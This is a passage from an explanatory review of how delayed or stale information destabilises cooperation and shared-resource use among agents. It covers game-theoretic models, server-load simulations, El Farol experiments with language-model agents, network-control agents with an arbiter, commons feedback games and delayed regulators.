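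Diversity also shortens metastable cooperation. When Huberman and Glance gave the twelve merged agents different requirements, with the same spread as their readings, the average time to collapse fell from about 5,000 steps to 1,300.

Larger differences can let cooperation build up in stages. In another simulation, a group of twelve contained three subgroups that needed to see 13%, 47% and 80% of the group contributing before they would contribute. All the agents started out defecting. The most willing subgroup began to contribute first, followed eventually by the second and then the third. Identical agents with the average requirement would have been less likely to reach cooperation. Diversity also helped when Huberman and Glance combined six willing agents, who were contributing at the start, with six reluctant ones, who were not. Half the group contributed for a long time, and then the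 whole group moved to either cooperation or defection, with equal probability. Identical agents with the average requirement would usually have moved quickly to full defection from the same start. Huberman and Glance add that other mixtures could make defection more likely.

### What the model takes for granted

The agents never check their assumptions about how they influence each other. In the opportunistic group with 99% accuracy, each agent thinks that contributing encourages others to contribute. Near the cooperative fixed point, however, an extra contributor makes others less willing by pushing some readings over the limit. An agent that learned its true influence would see no reason to contribute.

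Bandwagon agents also misjudge their influence. They think it is greatest when all twelve contribute, but a single defection then almost never changes another agent's decision. Cooperation in both groups therefore depends on a mistake that a learning agent might correct.

People may well make this mistake. Huberman and Glance cite experiments by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky in which many people treated their own decision to vote as a sign of how others would vote, although it couldn't cause others to do so. For AI agents, the belief could be partly justified, because copies of one language model often choose alike in similar situations. An agent's own choice may therefore be good evidence about the others' choices even if it doesn't influence them.

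The slope test applies to any group described by the delayed equation, whatever reasons the agents have for contributing. Old information can destabilize such a group if its agents cut their contributions sharply enough when they see others contributing more. Researchers who study public-goods games call a strategy hump-shaped if its contributions first rise and then fall as others contribute more. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) concludes that such a strategy can coexist stably with unconditional cooperators. Whether that mixture would remain stable with old information depends on how steeply the hump falls.

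The small groups in the simulations raise a further problem. The equation describes the average of a large group, so its predictions for ten agents are approximate. And larger groups may be more vulnerable to delay. Independent misreadings partly cancel out when an agent infers the total from a hundred contributions instead of ten, so agents agree more closely about when to free-ride. With 90% accuracy and the same 15% and 85% limits, the critical delay falls from 1.09 for ten agents to 0.37 for a hundred. (The hundred would need a horizon of 130 to have those limits.)

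Huberman and Glance also assume that agents' errors are independent. If every agent reads the same dashboard, an error on it doesn't spread out their decisions, so it can't damp an oscillation. It could also set off a collapse that independent errors would take thousands of steps to produce.

Huberman and Glance recommend dividing large organisations into small units and giving members timely information about overall output, because in their model smaller groups can sustain cooperation and shorter delays prevent oscillation. In related simulations reported in *Organizational Fluidity and Sustainable Cooperation*, Glance and Huberman (1993) found that groups whose members could move between units cooperated more than groups with a fixed structure or no structure.

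### Acting together or at different times

The agents in these simulations reconsider at random moments, which is itself stabilising. If they all reconsidered together once per round, each round's level of cooperation would be ρ applied to the previous round's. A small deviation from the fixed point would be multiplied by s each round, so the fixed point would be stable only if s were between −1 and 1. Every opportunistic group in the table above with an accuracy of 0.80 or more would be unstable, even if each round's results arrived immediately.

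In a different game, having all players act at the same time appeared to sustain cooperation. Martin Nowak and Robert May reported in 1992 that cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely on a grid. Each player played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and itself, then copied whichever of them had scored highest. With payoffs of 1.85 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise, about 32% of players cooperated on average.

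All the players in Nowak and May's simulation updated at the same instant. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), repeated it on a 99 × 99 grid, starting with one defector surrounded by cooperators. With simultaneous updates, they got the same elaborate, changing pattern. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Huberman and Glance argued that the earlier result might be an artefact of the simulation, since few natural or social systems have a global clock.

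In *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994), Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied with simulations in which cooperation survived under many conditions, including when players updated at different times. They returned to the subject in *Robustness of cooperation* (1996).

Both sides seem to have been right about different payoffs. In the textbook chapter *Robustness and fragility*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) confirm that cooperation disappears at T = 1.85 if players update one after another. They cite a finding that having about 15% of players out of step is enough to eliminate it. At the same payoffs, cooperation falls from about 32% to 3% if players choose at random 5% of the time. But with T = 1.3, more than half the players cooperate in the long run even with sequential updates, 5% random choices, no games against themselves and a small reward for mutual defection.

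A simulation in which AI agents all act at the same time could therefore be misleading about agents that act whenever they finish a task. Rerunning it with random timing would be an easy way to check.

Huberman and Glance also gave the players on the grid old scores while letting them update at different times. Longer delays led to more cooperation in the end, though with very long delays the grid took longer to settle. They gave no figures for this result and did not explain it.

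## Agents sharing a limited resource on stale reports

Suppose many agents send jobs to whichever of two identical servers looks less busy. They keep the servers about equally loaded when their reports are current, but when the reports are old, they keep choosing one server after it has filled up because it still looks free. Once the reports show that it is full, they all switch to the other server and overload that one. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, simulated this with 20 agents. The swings in load grew with the age of the reports, until all the agents were sometimes using one server while the other was idle.

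### Bad coordination or a social dilemma

These agents have no conflict of interest. An agent that moved from the crowded server to the idle one would gain, and so would the agents that stayed. The agents fail only because none of them knows where the others are going.

Sharing a resource is a social dilemma when an agent gains by using it but lowers the others' total payoff by more than it gains. Suppose each of ten agents can run its job on its own machine, which earns 2, or on a shared server, which earns each of its k users 10 − k. With four users, each earns 6. A fifth gains 3 by joining, but the other four each lose 1. Agents gain by joining until there are seven users, when the average payoff of all ten has fallen from 3.6 to 2.7. They would all do better by taking turns in groups of four, but each would gain by joining out of turn. Fresh reports could stop swings in either case, but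 they would not stop this overuse.

The El Farol bar problem is mainly about coordination. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes a version in which going to the bar has a positive payoff if attendance is at or below a threshold and a negative payoff if it is above, while staying at home has a payoff of zero. Once attendance reaches the threshold, nobody else wants to come, so an equilibrium can use all the space. But people know only past attendance, and if they all make the same prediction from it, they all go or all stay at home. In simulations where they use varied prediction rules, attendance hovers around the threshold without settling. In the minority game, a simpler version of the problem, an odd number of agents each choose one of two options, and those who choose the less popular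 one win.

### From steady use to chaos

In 1988, Huberman and Tad Hogg began to model what they called computational ecosystems, in which programs choose among computing resources without central control. Their chapter in *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems*, edited by Nadel and Stein (1993), describes the model. Let f be the share of agents using resource 1, with the rest using resource 2. It follows the same delayed equation that Huberman and Glance later applied to public goods, with f in place of x. Here ρ is the probability that an agent prefers resource 1, judging by reports that are τ units of time old:

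ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂)/2σ)].

The gain functions G₁ and G₂ give the payoff from each resource, and σ measures how badly agents misjudge these payoffs. The error function, erf, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so agents choose at random when the payoffs are equal and almost always choose the better resource when the gap is large.

In Huberman and Hogg's main example,

G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂ = 4 + 3f.

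Resource 2's payoff falls as more agents use it. Resource 1's payoff first rises as agents join, as it might if they shared partial results, but crowding lowers it once about two-thirds of the agents are there. At f = 0.75, both resources have a payoff of 6.25, which is also the highest possible average. Well-informed selfish agents would therefore settle on the same split a central planner would choose, so this example is not a social dilemma.

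The slope test from the previous section shows how much delay the system can tolerate. With α = 1, it gives these results:

| Misjudgement σ | Share using resource 1 at the fixed point | Average payoff there | Slope of ρ | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 6.23 | −3.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 6.20 | −1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 62% | 6.13 | −0.7 | Stable at any delay |

Misjudging the payoffs moves the agents away from the best allocation, but the loss here is small and the system can tolerate much older information. With σ = 0.25, agents that decide on average once per unit of time need reports less than about 0.57 units old.

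Above the critical delay, the share of agents using resource 1 oscillates regularly at first. With σ = 0.25 and a delay of 10, Huberman and Hogg find chaos. Resource 1's payoff rises and then falls as more agents use it, which helps to explain why the swings become complicated. If agents read that nobody is using resource 1, the two resources look equally good, and half the agents choose it. If they read that half are using it, it looks better, and 97% choose it. If they read that 97% are using it, it looks overcrowded, and almost nobody chooses it. These steps would repeat every three rounds if all the agents chose at the same time, but in the model they choose at random moments and the movement never repeats exactly.

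According to Billard's *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information*, Kephart, Hogg and Huberman showed in 1989 that simulations of individual agents agree with the equation. Billard also warns that averaging several runs can hide oscillations that persist in every run, because the runs gradually drift out of step.

Huberman and Hogg also report measurements from Spawn, a real system in which programs bid for time on nine workstations. Prices kept fluctuating but reached a rough equilibrium, and faster machines cost more in proportion to their speed. These results were encouraging for small computing markets, though the measurements didn't test the effects of delay.

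### Rewarding agents that use older information

An agent can cope with a delay if the swings are regular. If they repeat every 22 units of time, a report that is 22 units old describes the present correctly, so an agent whose newest report is 10 units old does better to use the one from 22 units ago. But when many agents do this, their choices change the pattern they were relying on. Huberman and Hogg warn that programs that try to anticipate future loads can destabilise the whole system.

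*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) presents their remedy, which rewards whichever way of using old information currently works. Agents of different types add different extra delays to their reports, and types that earn more become more common. The chapter in Nadel and Stein applies this to the chaotic example above. Agents with extra delays of about 12, 26 and 34 increased the most, and the chaos died out. Those delays suit swings with periods of 22, 36 and 44. As in copying populations with varied delays, the agents' reports came from different parts of the cycle, though no agent received fresher information.

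The system is less stable than the equations suggest. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, simulated 5,000 agents with a similar reward scheme and found long calm periods broken by sudden bursts of instability. Many mixes of types can keep the system steady, so as agents keep switching types, the mix drifts at random until it reaches one that cannot damp the swings. A burst follows, and the rewards then restore a stable mix. When agents switched types faster, the bursts came more often but ended sooner.

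The remedy also assumes that rewards reflect what agents are currently earning. Huberman and Hogg acknowledge that rewards based on past averages could lead to very different behaviour. An operator that ranks its agents on last month's results would be rewarding them on past averages.

### Refusing requests at random

Klein and colleagues object that the owner of a shared resource usually can't control how its users choose. They instead have each server refuse new requests with a probability proportional to its current load. A refused agent tries the other server. Because busier servers refuse more often, a refusal gives the agent current information about load even when its report is out of date.

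They tested this in two simulations. In one, agents queued, so a longer queue meant a longer wait. In the other, early users took the most valuable places, as early cinema-goers take the best seats.

| Age of reports | Time to finish a job, without refusals | With refusals | Value of place, without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 160 | 160 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
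| 100 | 167 | 161 | 7.6 | 9.6 |

Refusals removed almost all the damage from delay, but they were frequent. The queuing servers refused about a third of requests. In the cinema version, the refusal rate was around 60%, and agents finished about 9% fewer jobs because they had to keep repeating requests.

When there is no delay, the servers can avoid most refusals by checking their recent load for regular swings and refusing requests only if they find them. In simulations, this cut refusals to zero in the queuing version and 6% in the cinema version. Each server also compares its load with the other's. If both rise and fall together, total demand is changing, but if one rises as the other falls, the agents are probably reacting to old reports. All the simulations had only two servers.

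Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, found by simulation and analysis that false information about queues can also damp the swings. Random refusals seem preferable because nobody has to lie. Polenakis and colleagues suggest a third approach, in which the venue raises its price when it expects a crowd. But a price based on old attendance figures could create another delay.

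### Language models at the bar

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 El Farol games in which three or four language-model agents each chose whether to go to a bar with room for one or two. An agent scored a point for going when there was room or staying away when the bar was overcrowded, and lost a point otherwise. The prompts gave the agents personalities, such as optimist or contrarian. Larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overcrowded the bar 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku).

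Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those of agents that each go with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. Those agents would overcrowd the bar 25.9% of the time with three agents and one place, and 31.25% with four agents and two places. But the prompts asked the models to maximise their own scores, which the agents in this baseline don't do. In the equilibrium where every agent chooses at random, agents would go more often and overcrowd the bar 50% of the time in the first case and about 57% in the second. By that standard, the smaller models behaved much like ordinary self-interested players, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. The gap between large and small models is also uncertain, because Mori and Johnson did not hold everything else constant across runs.

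Agents in this experiment learned the attendance after every round, so the only delay was the one-round lag that comes from choosing simultaneously. The researchers did not vary that lag.

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The prompt gave them no goal, but the bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above that level. Agents inside learned about crowding at once, while those outside had to rely on memory and messages from others outside, so they probably learned about it late. The researchers did not measure or vary this delay. Agents could move only one square at a time, which may have helped attendance settle by preventing them from all arriving or leaving together.

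### A server that recovers before its status report

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested language models with two simulated servers. Sixteen agents each had one job to get processed within four rounds. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two.

In a preliminary test, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose server A. The ten that A rejected switched to server B, which had been idle, and the eight still waiting after that returned to A. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished its jobs sooner. The switching seen with visible counts looks just like the mechanism at the start of this section, but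 the test ran for too few rounds to show whether it would have continued.

In the main experiment, server A was out of service for the first two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still showed no capacity, so agents avoided A when it was free. In a controlled test where no agent had yet succeeded at A, Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in none of the 1,152 decisions unless the prompt explained that A might recover. In one version of the full game, adding that explanation reduced the share of deadlines Luna missed from 61% to 7%.

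The researchers then gave agents a record of a successful request to A. Nine jobs remained with one round left, so the two servers could complete only eight. Luna, Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to B and completed 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74% probability, they would have completed 7.4 on average. The shortfall was a failure to coordinate, because an agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have been certain to succeed at B but had only a two-in-three chance at A.

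Agents with the same model and the same prompt can divide themselves up only by chance. Ezaki and colleagues therefore added a number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
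| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol and Gemini chose A about as often when the numbers were different as when they were the same. Different numbers helped because agents in the same group no longer all made the same choice. In another test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but usually did when it was higher. Haiku and Luna mostly ignored the numbers. But when the prompt included a rule that assigned a server to every number, Haiku spread its requests well, and groups completed 7.46 jobs on average.

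This study varied the delay, but only between one round and two. With the shorter delay, the ordinary report already showed that A had recovered, so the success record had much less effect on Luna and Haiku. The experiment does not show how much delay would cause sustained swings. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had an extra round.

### Two agents controlling one radio network

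Agents can also disturb a shared resource because their goals conflict. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, studied two agents that controlled a mobile network's capacity, which is measured in resource blocks. A latency agent raised one group of users' quota when their messages took more than 18 milliseconds. An energy agent lowered the cap on total capacity when less than 72% of it was in use. The agents acted every five seconds, each changing its setting by two blocks at a time, and an action took about seven seconds to influence a later decision. Both agents followed fixed rules, so the experiment is not evidence about language models.

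The energy agent sees spare capacity for the protected users as waste, so it lowers the cap. Latency then rises, and the latency agent asks for a larger quota. Each agent also keeps changing its setting until its earlier changes show up in the data, so it tends to overshoot. Natanzi and Tang argue that if the two agents' responses together amplify a disturbance, the system must enter a limit cycle.

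They only sketch the proof, and the sketch has a gap. They argue that the system can't stay near its balance point, but they don't rule out that it settles somewhere else. A larger quota lowers the cap, and a lower cap raises the quota, so the two settings might move to their limits and stay there.

The proposed remedy is an arbiter that checks every change the agents request. It rejects a change if the quotas would exceed the cap, if the same setting changed within the last eight seconds, or if the change is too small to matter. The eight-second wait is longer than the delay, so each accepted change should reflect earlier changes to that setting. According to a second proof sketch, the agents eventually stop at a workable state, though not necessarily the best one.

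The researchers tested the arbiter on working 5G software with simulated radio signals, with five six-minute runs for each arrangement.

| Average over five runs | No agents | Latency agent alone | Both agents | Both with arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the cap after settling, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Range of the protected quota after settling, in blocks | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
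| Other users' data rate too low | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| Protected users' latency too high | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

The arbiter clearly steadied both settings and protected the other users, although latency for the protected users was worse than in any other arrangement. The evidence for a limit cycle is much weaker. The cap stayed still when the latency agent ran alone, but that agent cannot change the cap. The energy agent was not run alone, and it might have moved the cap just as much as both agents did together. When the load rose a second time, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, or at most three steps. The other users also fared worse with the latency agent alone than with both agents, so their trouble did not depend on the conflict between the agents.

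It is also unclear whether the arbiter worked by dealing with the delay. Of the 548 changes it rejected, 537 would have pushed the quotas above the cap, and only 11 broke the eight-second rule. Natanzi and Tang did not vary the delay or the size of the steps. Testing the eight-second rule alone at several delays would show whether it makes a difference.

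## Environments and regulators that respond late

Many shared resources recover slowly, unlike a crowded server, which is free again as soon as its users leave. A fishery may need years to regrow, and a code base full of untested changes can keep breaking for months after every agent has started testing properly. Agents that share such a resource may respond late even with up-to-date information, because the damage they see comes from what they and others did earlier. Enforcement is also late when a regulator punishes agents today for what it saw last month. The results below are theorems, calculations and simulations of simple programs, apart from one experiment with people and one set of experiments with language models.

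### A commons that changes the game

*An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models a resource whose condition n runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). When the resource is rich, agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. When it is depleted, cooperating earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defecting earns 3 and 0, so cooperating is best whatever the partner does. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two sets.

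Agents copy success, cooperators repair the resource and defectors wear it down:

εx′ = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

n′ = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

Here θ is how fast cooperators repair the resource relative to how fast defectors damage it, and ε is how fast the resource changes relative to the speed of copying. (With other payoffs, the factor 1 + x becomes (P − S) + [(T − R) − (P − S)]x.) In the first equation, cooperation spreads when the resource is less than half full and declines when it is more than half full. In the second, with θ = 2, the resource improves when more than a third of agents cooperate. Cooperation and the resource both stay constant at x = 1/3 and n = 1/2, but a population that starts anywhere else with both behaviours present never reaches that point.

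Suppose that ε = 1, the resource is at 10%, and a third of agents cooperate. Cooperation has the higher payoff, so it spreads, and the resource starts to recover. By the time the resource is half full, 82% of agents cooperate. Defecting then becomes more profitable and cooperation declines, but the resource keeps growing until the share of cooperators is back to a third, when the resource peaks at 90%. Defection keeps spreading while the resource is plentiful, and only 5% of agents cooperate by the time the resource has fallen back to half. The resource reaches its low of 10% when cooperation has recovered to a third, and the cycle repeats. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

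The model has no explicit delay, but the resource has a similar effect because it accumulates the effects of past behaviour. When the swings are small, the resource's condition trails the share of cooperators by a quarter of a cycle, the same lag that sustains an oscillation in a copying population at the critical delay. A slower resource lengthens the whole cycle, but the lag is still a quarter of it, so the resource's speed doesn't affect whether the swings persist.

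A disturbance moves the population to a larger or smaller swing, which repeats until the next disturbance, so these swings are not limit cycles. The payoffs are also odd, since two cooperators earn 5 in a depleted commons and only 3 in a rich one. Swapping the payoffs keeps the algebra simple, and Weitz and colleagues then allow any payoffs that favour defection when the resource is rich.

### When the swings grow or die out

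With other payoffs, the outcome depends on how much agents gain by changing their behaviour before or after everyone else. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) describes four such gains. An agent can lead a gold rush by defecting first in a rich commons, or follow one by defecting after everyone else has. It can also lead or follow an environmental movement by cooperating first, or after everyone else has, in a depleted commons.

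If all four gains are positive, the swings grow in Weitz and colleagues' model when the two gains from following, multiplied together, exceed the two gains from leading, multiplied together. If the product for leading is larger, the population settles. Tilman and colleagues' model has the same condition for cycles, but it adds a second one because their resource also grows or decays by itself. In the simplest case,

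n′ = ε(x − n),

so the condition of the resource moves towards the share of cooperators. The next table applies both models to four sets of payoffs. The subscript 1 marks payoffs in a rich commons and 0 marks those in a depleted one.

| | Standard payoffs, swapped | Weitz and colleagues, example 1 | Weitz and colleagues, example 2 | Tilman and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading a gold rush (T₁ − R₁) | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
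| Following a gold rush (P₁ − S₁) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Leading an environmental movement (S₀ − P₀) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Following an environmental movement (R₀ − T₀) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Product for following | 2 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Product for leading | 2 | 0.125 | 2.85 | 2 |
| Outcome if only agents change the resource | The same swing repeats | Swings grow | Settles | Swings grow |
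| Outcome if it also changes by itself | Settles | Cycles if slow enough | Settles | Cycles if slow enough |

The first model swings endlessly only because the standard payoffs happen to lie exactly on the boundary. The same payoffs produce no lasting swings in Tilman and colleagues' model. When a resource changes partly by itself, its condition lags behind behaviour by less than a quarter of a cycle, and the swings die out unless something else reinforces them. Large gains from following others can reinforce them, because each agent that changes its behaviour makes the same change more attractive to others.

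Even then, the population cycles only if the resource is slow. In the last column, ε must be below about 0.065, so the resource takes more than 15 units of time to close 63% of the gap between its present condition and the one it is moving towards. A faster resource corrects the agents' behavior before their swings build up.

When the swings in Weitz and colleagues' model grow, each one brings the population closer to full cooperation or full defection, with the resource almost full or almost empty. The population stays near these extremes longer each time, and the swings never settle into a limit cycle. A finite group would eventually lose one of the two behaviours permanently, as in the extreme swings of copying populations.

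Tilman and colleagues also show that a simple fishery doesn't cycle. Each boat's profit depends on the stock and on its own effort, so it gains the same by leading as by following, and the two products are equal. If low effort leaves enough fish for profitable fishing and high effort doesn't, the fleet settles on a mix of the two. Letting the price of fish fall as catches rise doesn't produce cycles either, because it affects every boat alike. But cycles can appear if boats become more efficient at a way of fishing as more of them use it, because this rewards followers.

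If nobody gains by leading in either direction, the population ends up all cooperating or all defecting, depending on where it starts. If leading pays off in only one direction, the resource's speed can have more complicated effects. In one of Tilman and colleagues' examples, only the environmental movement is worth leading. Slowing the resource makes a limit cycle possible at first, but slowing it further removes the cycle, and the whole population then adopts the low-impact behaviour.

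Weitz and colleagues also considered depleted commons in which cooperating isn't always best. If agents still play a prisoner's dilemma there, they all defect and the resource stays depleted. A stag hunt has the same result from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators may restore the resource for a while, but agents then start defecting in the rich commons, and once they have depleted it, nobody gains by being the first to cooperate. In a snowdrift game, the resource recovers only if the stable mix in a depleted commons contains more than 1/(1 + θ) cooperators. Weitz and colleagues conclude that preventing the tragedy requires rewarding agents that cooperate in a depleted commons while others defect, though that reward is not always sufficient.

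### Contributions that take time to work

*Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines an explicit delay with punishment. Everyone in the model harvests the same amount from a renewable resource. Cooperators also give something back, which improves the resource only after a delay τ. An inspector catches defectors with some probability and fines them immediately.

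If every cooperator gives back a fixed amount, the delay has no effect on the outcome. A cooperator gives up the same amount whatever the state of the resource, so everyone ends up cooperating if the expected fine is larger than that amount and defecting if it is smaller. Delay had no effect in the prisoner's dilemma with late payoffs for the same reason, since the payoff gap never changed sign.

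If cooperators give back a fixed share of their harvest, the gap can change sign. They harvest more when the resource is richer, so they also contribute more. The contribution is therefore smaller than the fine when the resource is poor and larger when it is rich. This can produce a stable mix of cooperators and defectors, but a long enough delay makes the mix unstable. With Yan and colleagues' parameters, the critical delay is 58.26. The population settles when the delay is 50 and keeps oscillating when it is 59.

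These swings can occur only when fines are moderate. If the expected fine exceeds what a cooperator would give back when everyone cooperates, full cooperation is stable at any delay. If the expected fine is less than what a cooperator would give back when everyone else defects, and the resource grows fast enough to survive full defection, then full defection is stable at any delay. Punishment can't keep a resource from running out if it grows too slowly, because even a fully cooperative population harvests more than the resource can replace.

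*Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different kind of delay. Its agents play a blend of two games, and the level of cooperation τ time units earlier determines the blend. Late feedback causes lasting cycles only when the blend has a suitable fixed point to destabilise.

Heavy punishment may not always protect a slow resource outside Yan and colleagues' model, in which the inspector never fines a cooperator and fining costs nothing. *Why do you keep punishing me?* reports an experiment in which people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk managed a shared resource with time delays and could punish each other. Punishment did not prevent overuse, and it could lower participants' payoffs when the delay was longer. Communication reduced this harm but did not raise payoffs above those of groups that could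 neither punish nor communicate.

### A regulator that acts on old reports

Yan and colleagues' fines are prompt, but real enforcement often takes time. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, a preprint by an independent researcher, models a regulator that responds late. Let x now be the share of agents that break the rules. Breaking them gains an agent a, and a regulator that punishes it imposes a penalty C. The probability of punishment, p, depends on the share of rule-breakers τ units of time ago:

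x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − C·p(x(t − τ))]

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x_c))).

The curve of p is S-shaped. The regulator punishes few rule-breakers when x is well below the threshold x_c, half of them at the threshold, and nearly all of them well above it. The sharpness k determines how suddenly it changes from tolerance to punishment. (This is not quite a social dilemma, because rule-breaking in the model does no harm to anyone else's payoff.)

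At the fixed point, the expected penalty cancels the gain, so p = a/C. In Itkin's worked case, a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and x_c = 0.72. The regulator must then punish 2/7 of rule-breakers, which happens at

x = 0.72 + (1/10) ln(2/5) ≈ 0.63.

Near that point, the equation has the same form as the one for copying populations, u′(t) = −b u(t − τ), and so the same test applies: the fixed point is stable if bτ is less than π/2. Here

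b = k·a·x(1 − x)(1 − a/C) ≈ 3.34,

which gives a critical delay of about 0.47. Just above it, the share of rule-breakers rises and falls with a period of about 1.9. Agents start breaking rules while the regulator is still acting on reports from a quiet period. The regulator then punishes them heavily because of reports from the busy period, and it continues after most of them have stopped.

Itkin also proves that, for any S-shaped response of this form, these swings start small and grow gradually as the delay increases past the critical value. A regulator that is slightly too slow therefore causes a small limit cycle rather than a sudden collapse.

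A sharper response lowers the critical delay because the regulator reacts more strongly to each change in the reports, which makes its mistakes larger when the reports are old. One extra percentage point of rule-breakers raises the probability of punishment by about two points at k = 10 and about four at k = 20. The table uses the formula with the other values unchanged.

| Sharpness k | Rule-breakers at the fixed point | Critical delay |
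|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 1.51 |
| 5 | 54% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.47 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 40 | 70% | 0.13 |

In this example, the gentler regulator also has fewer rule-breakers, because it starts punishing well before rule-breaking reaches the threshold. That advantage would disappear if the gain were more than half the penalty, because the fixed point would then lie above the threshold, where a gentle regulator punishes less than a sharp one.

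Doubling the penalty C to 14 reduces the share of rule-breakers from 63% to 54%, but it also shortens the critical delay to 0.37. A larger gain a from breaking rules shortens the critical delay too, but only while a is less than half of C, because the factor a(1 − a/C) shrinks beyond that point. Itkin states that the effect holds for any gain below the penalty, but with C = 7 and a = 5, the critical delay rises to 0.72.

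### Fixed, reactive and learning agents

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each step, an agent is loyal, moderate or radical (activity levels 0, 1 and 2). Higher activity earns more, especially if the agent's neighbours are also active, but brings a larger penalty if the regulator punishes the agent. The regulator responds to the average activity a fixed number of steps earlier, weighted towards more visible agents.

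The main experiment compares three types of agent. Fixed-policy agents choose at random with constant probabilities and are radical 8% of the time. Reactive agents follow a threshold rule based on the old alarm level, their neighbours' influence and whether the regulator has just punished them, but they remember nothing from earlier steps. Q-learning agents lower their estimate of the value of radical behaviour when they are punished for it, so past punishments affect their later choices.

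Itkin ran each combination 50 times for 500 steps, with k = 10, and counted the runs that ended in what the paper calls "runaway".

| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy agents | Reactive agents | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" here means only that the share of radical agents exceeded 40% at some point in the second half of the run, not that it grew without limit. In all such runs, the average share over that half was at most 30%. The percentage of runs counted as runaway depends on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 50% lowers the figure for reactive agents at a delay of 20 from 96% to 64%, although the order of the three groups stays the same.

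The result for reactive agents is the clearest evidence that delay matters. Every run was stable with no delay, and 90% were still stable at a delay of two steps. At three steps, 62% were runaways. Only the delay changed, so it must have caused the difference.

The result for the fixed-policy agents is less informative. These agents ignore the regulator, so its delay can't affect them, and when each of 240 agents is radical 8% of the time, at least 40% of them will almost never be radical at once. A fixed population that was radical half the time would count as a runaway at every delay. The stability of the fixed-policy agents shows that the swings require agents to respond to the regulator, but it isn't a reason to build agents that ignore it.

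Itkin concludes from the Q-learners that learning protects against delay, because remembered punishments discourage agents from exploiting every quiet period. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Q-learners also change their behaviour gradually, and slower adjustment alone raises the critical delay in the equation. They explore at random 8% of the time, and each learns from its own experience, so they are less likely than agents with a shared rule to all switch at once. Both differences would reduce the swings even if memory had no effect. Varying the reactive agents' thresholds or slowing their responses would help separate these explanations. Itkin tested only one reactive rule and acknowledges that others might be more or less sensitive to delay.

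The protection is also partial. With no delay, Q-learners did worse than reactive agents, and their runaway rate was still rising at the longest delays. In a separate test with k = 20, the runaway rate rose from 10% with no delay to 72% at a delay of 30 steps. With no delay, only 46% of the runs in that test were stable, and most of the rest oscillated below the 40% line.

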